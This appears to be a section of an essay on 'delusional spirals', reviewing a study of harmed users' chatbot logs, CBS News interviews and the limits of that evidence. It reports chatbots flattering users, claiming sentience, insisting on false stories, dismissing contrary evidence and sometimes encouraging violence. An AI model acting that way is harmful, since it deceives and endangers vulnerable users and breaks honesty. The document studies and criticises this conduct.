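In the best-documented cases of harm, chatbots mostly affirmed users' false beliefs. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up false beliefs. Bing, by contrast, contradicted a user's true belief.

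For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. (CBS News mistakenly describes the material as 19 conversations.) The researchers listed 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model check each message for the features relevant to it.

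The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages by one figure in the paper and more than 80% by another. They attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Nine of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel.

One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the paper gives both 33.3% and 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence. Even 17% is alarming, because the chatbot should have tried to calm these users down.

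CBS News interviewed five people about similar experiences. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he had developed a mathematical framework that could change the world, encouraged him to warn government agencies about it, and then said they were watching him. The framework mixed real mathematics with nonsense. Chad Nicholls spent six months and a lot of money on a therapy chatbot that ChatGPT had led him to think was a breakthrough, while his own tests kept failing.

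A spiral differs from gaslighting in that these chatbots mostly told users they were exceptional, whereas Gregory makes Paula trust herself less. But when users sometimes doubted what they were hearing, the chatbots could be as insistent as Bing. When Nicholls repeatedly asked whether his project was real, ChatGPT answered, "Oh yeah, absolutely." While Micky Small waited on a beach for the soulmate it had promised her, it told her, "I am absolutely sure." Moore and colleagues also found that chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the story they were telling, which the researchers count as a form of sycophancy.

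Small's choice was much more like the wife's in *Gas Light* than like the Bing user's. To distrust the chatbot, she had to give up both a companion she talked to almost every day and the soulmate it had described. Spirals may therefore meet two conditions that the Bing conversation did not, that the user trusts the chatbot and that she would lose something important by doubting it. Nobody has shown that the chatbots had an aim here either.

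### What interviews and selected logs cannot show

We can't determine how common spirals are from either source. Moore and colleagues recruited many participants through a support group and left out logs without signs of delusion. All five people CBS News interviewed belong to such a group. That group and another for friends and relatives together have more than 300 members worldwide, but they joined because something had gone wrong.

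In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 people. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own method for detecting such signs, and it doesn't show how many of these people became ill because of ChatGPT.

The logs can't establish causes either. A sycophantic chatbot may lead someone into a delusion, but a person who is already becoming deluded may also steer the chatbot towards agreement. When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. According to the paper's abstract, such messages might keep people talking or might appear once people are already deeply involved. The researchers had no diagnoses and no record of how users were doing beforehand.

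The study also had no comparison group. Chatbots flatter many people who never become deluded, so a high rate of sycophancy in these 19 logs doesn't show that sycophancy set them apart from other users' logs. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, and only 11.8% were with GPT-5, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that developers need to test for such behaviour on realistic long conversations with vulnerable people, which existing collections of ordinary chats do not capture.

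The labels are uncertain too. The language model's labels matched those of most human raters on 77.9% of the messages the raters checked, but agreement was much lower for some features. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, agreement was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the data are a poor guide to how often chatbots made false claims about what they could do.

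It is also hard to tell from a log what a user believes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, instructs its raters to mark a distorted belief as "unknown" unless there is clear evidence that the user did or did not adopt it. Replies such as "That's interesting" don't count as belief. Similarly, in an argument about the date, a user who stops objecting after a chatbot has called them confused for the third time may have changed their mind or may just have given up on the chatbot.
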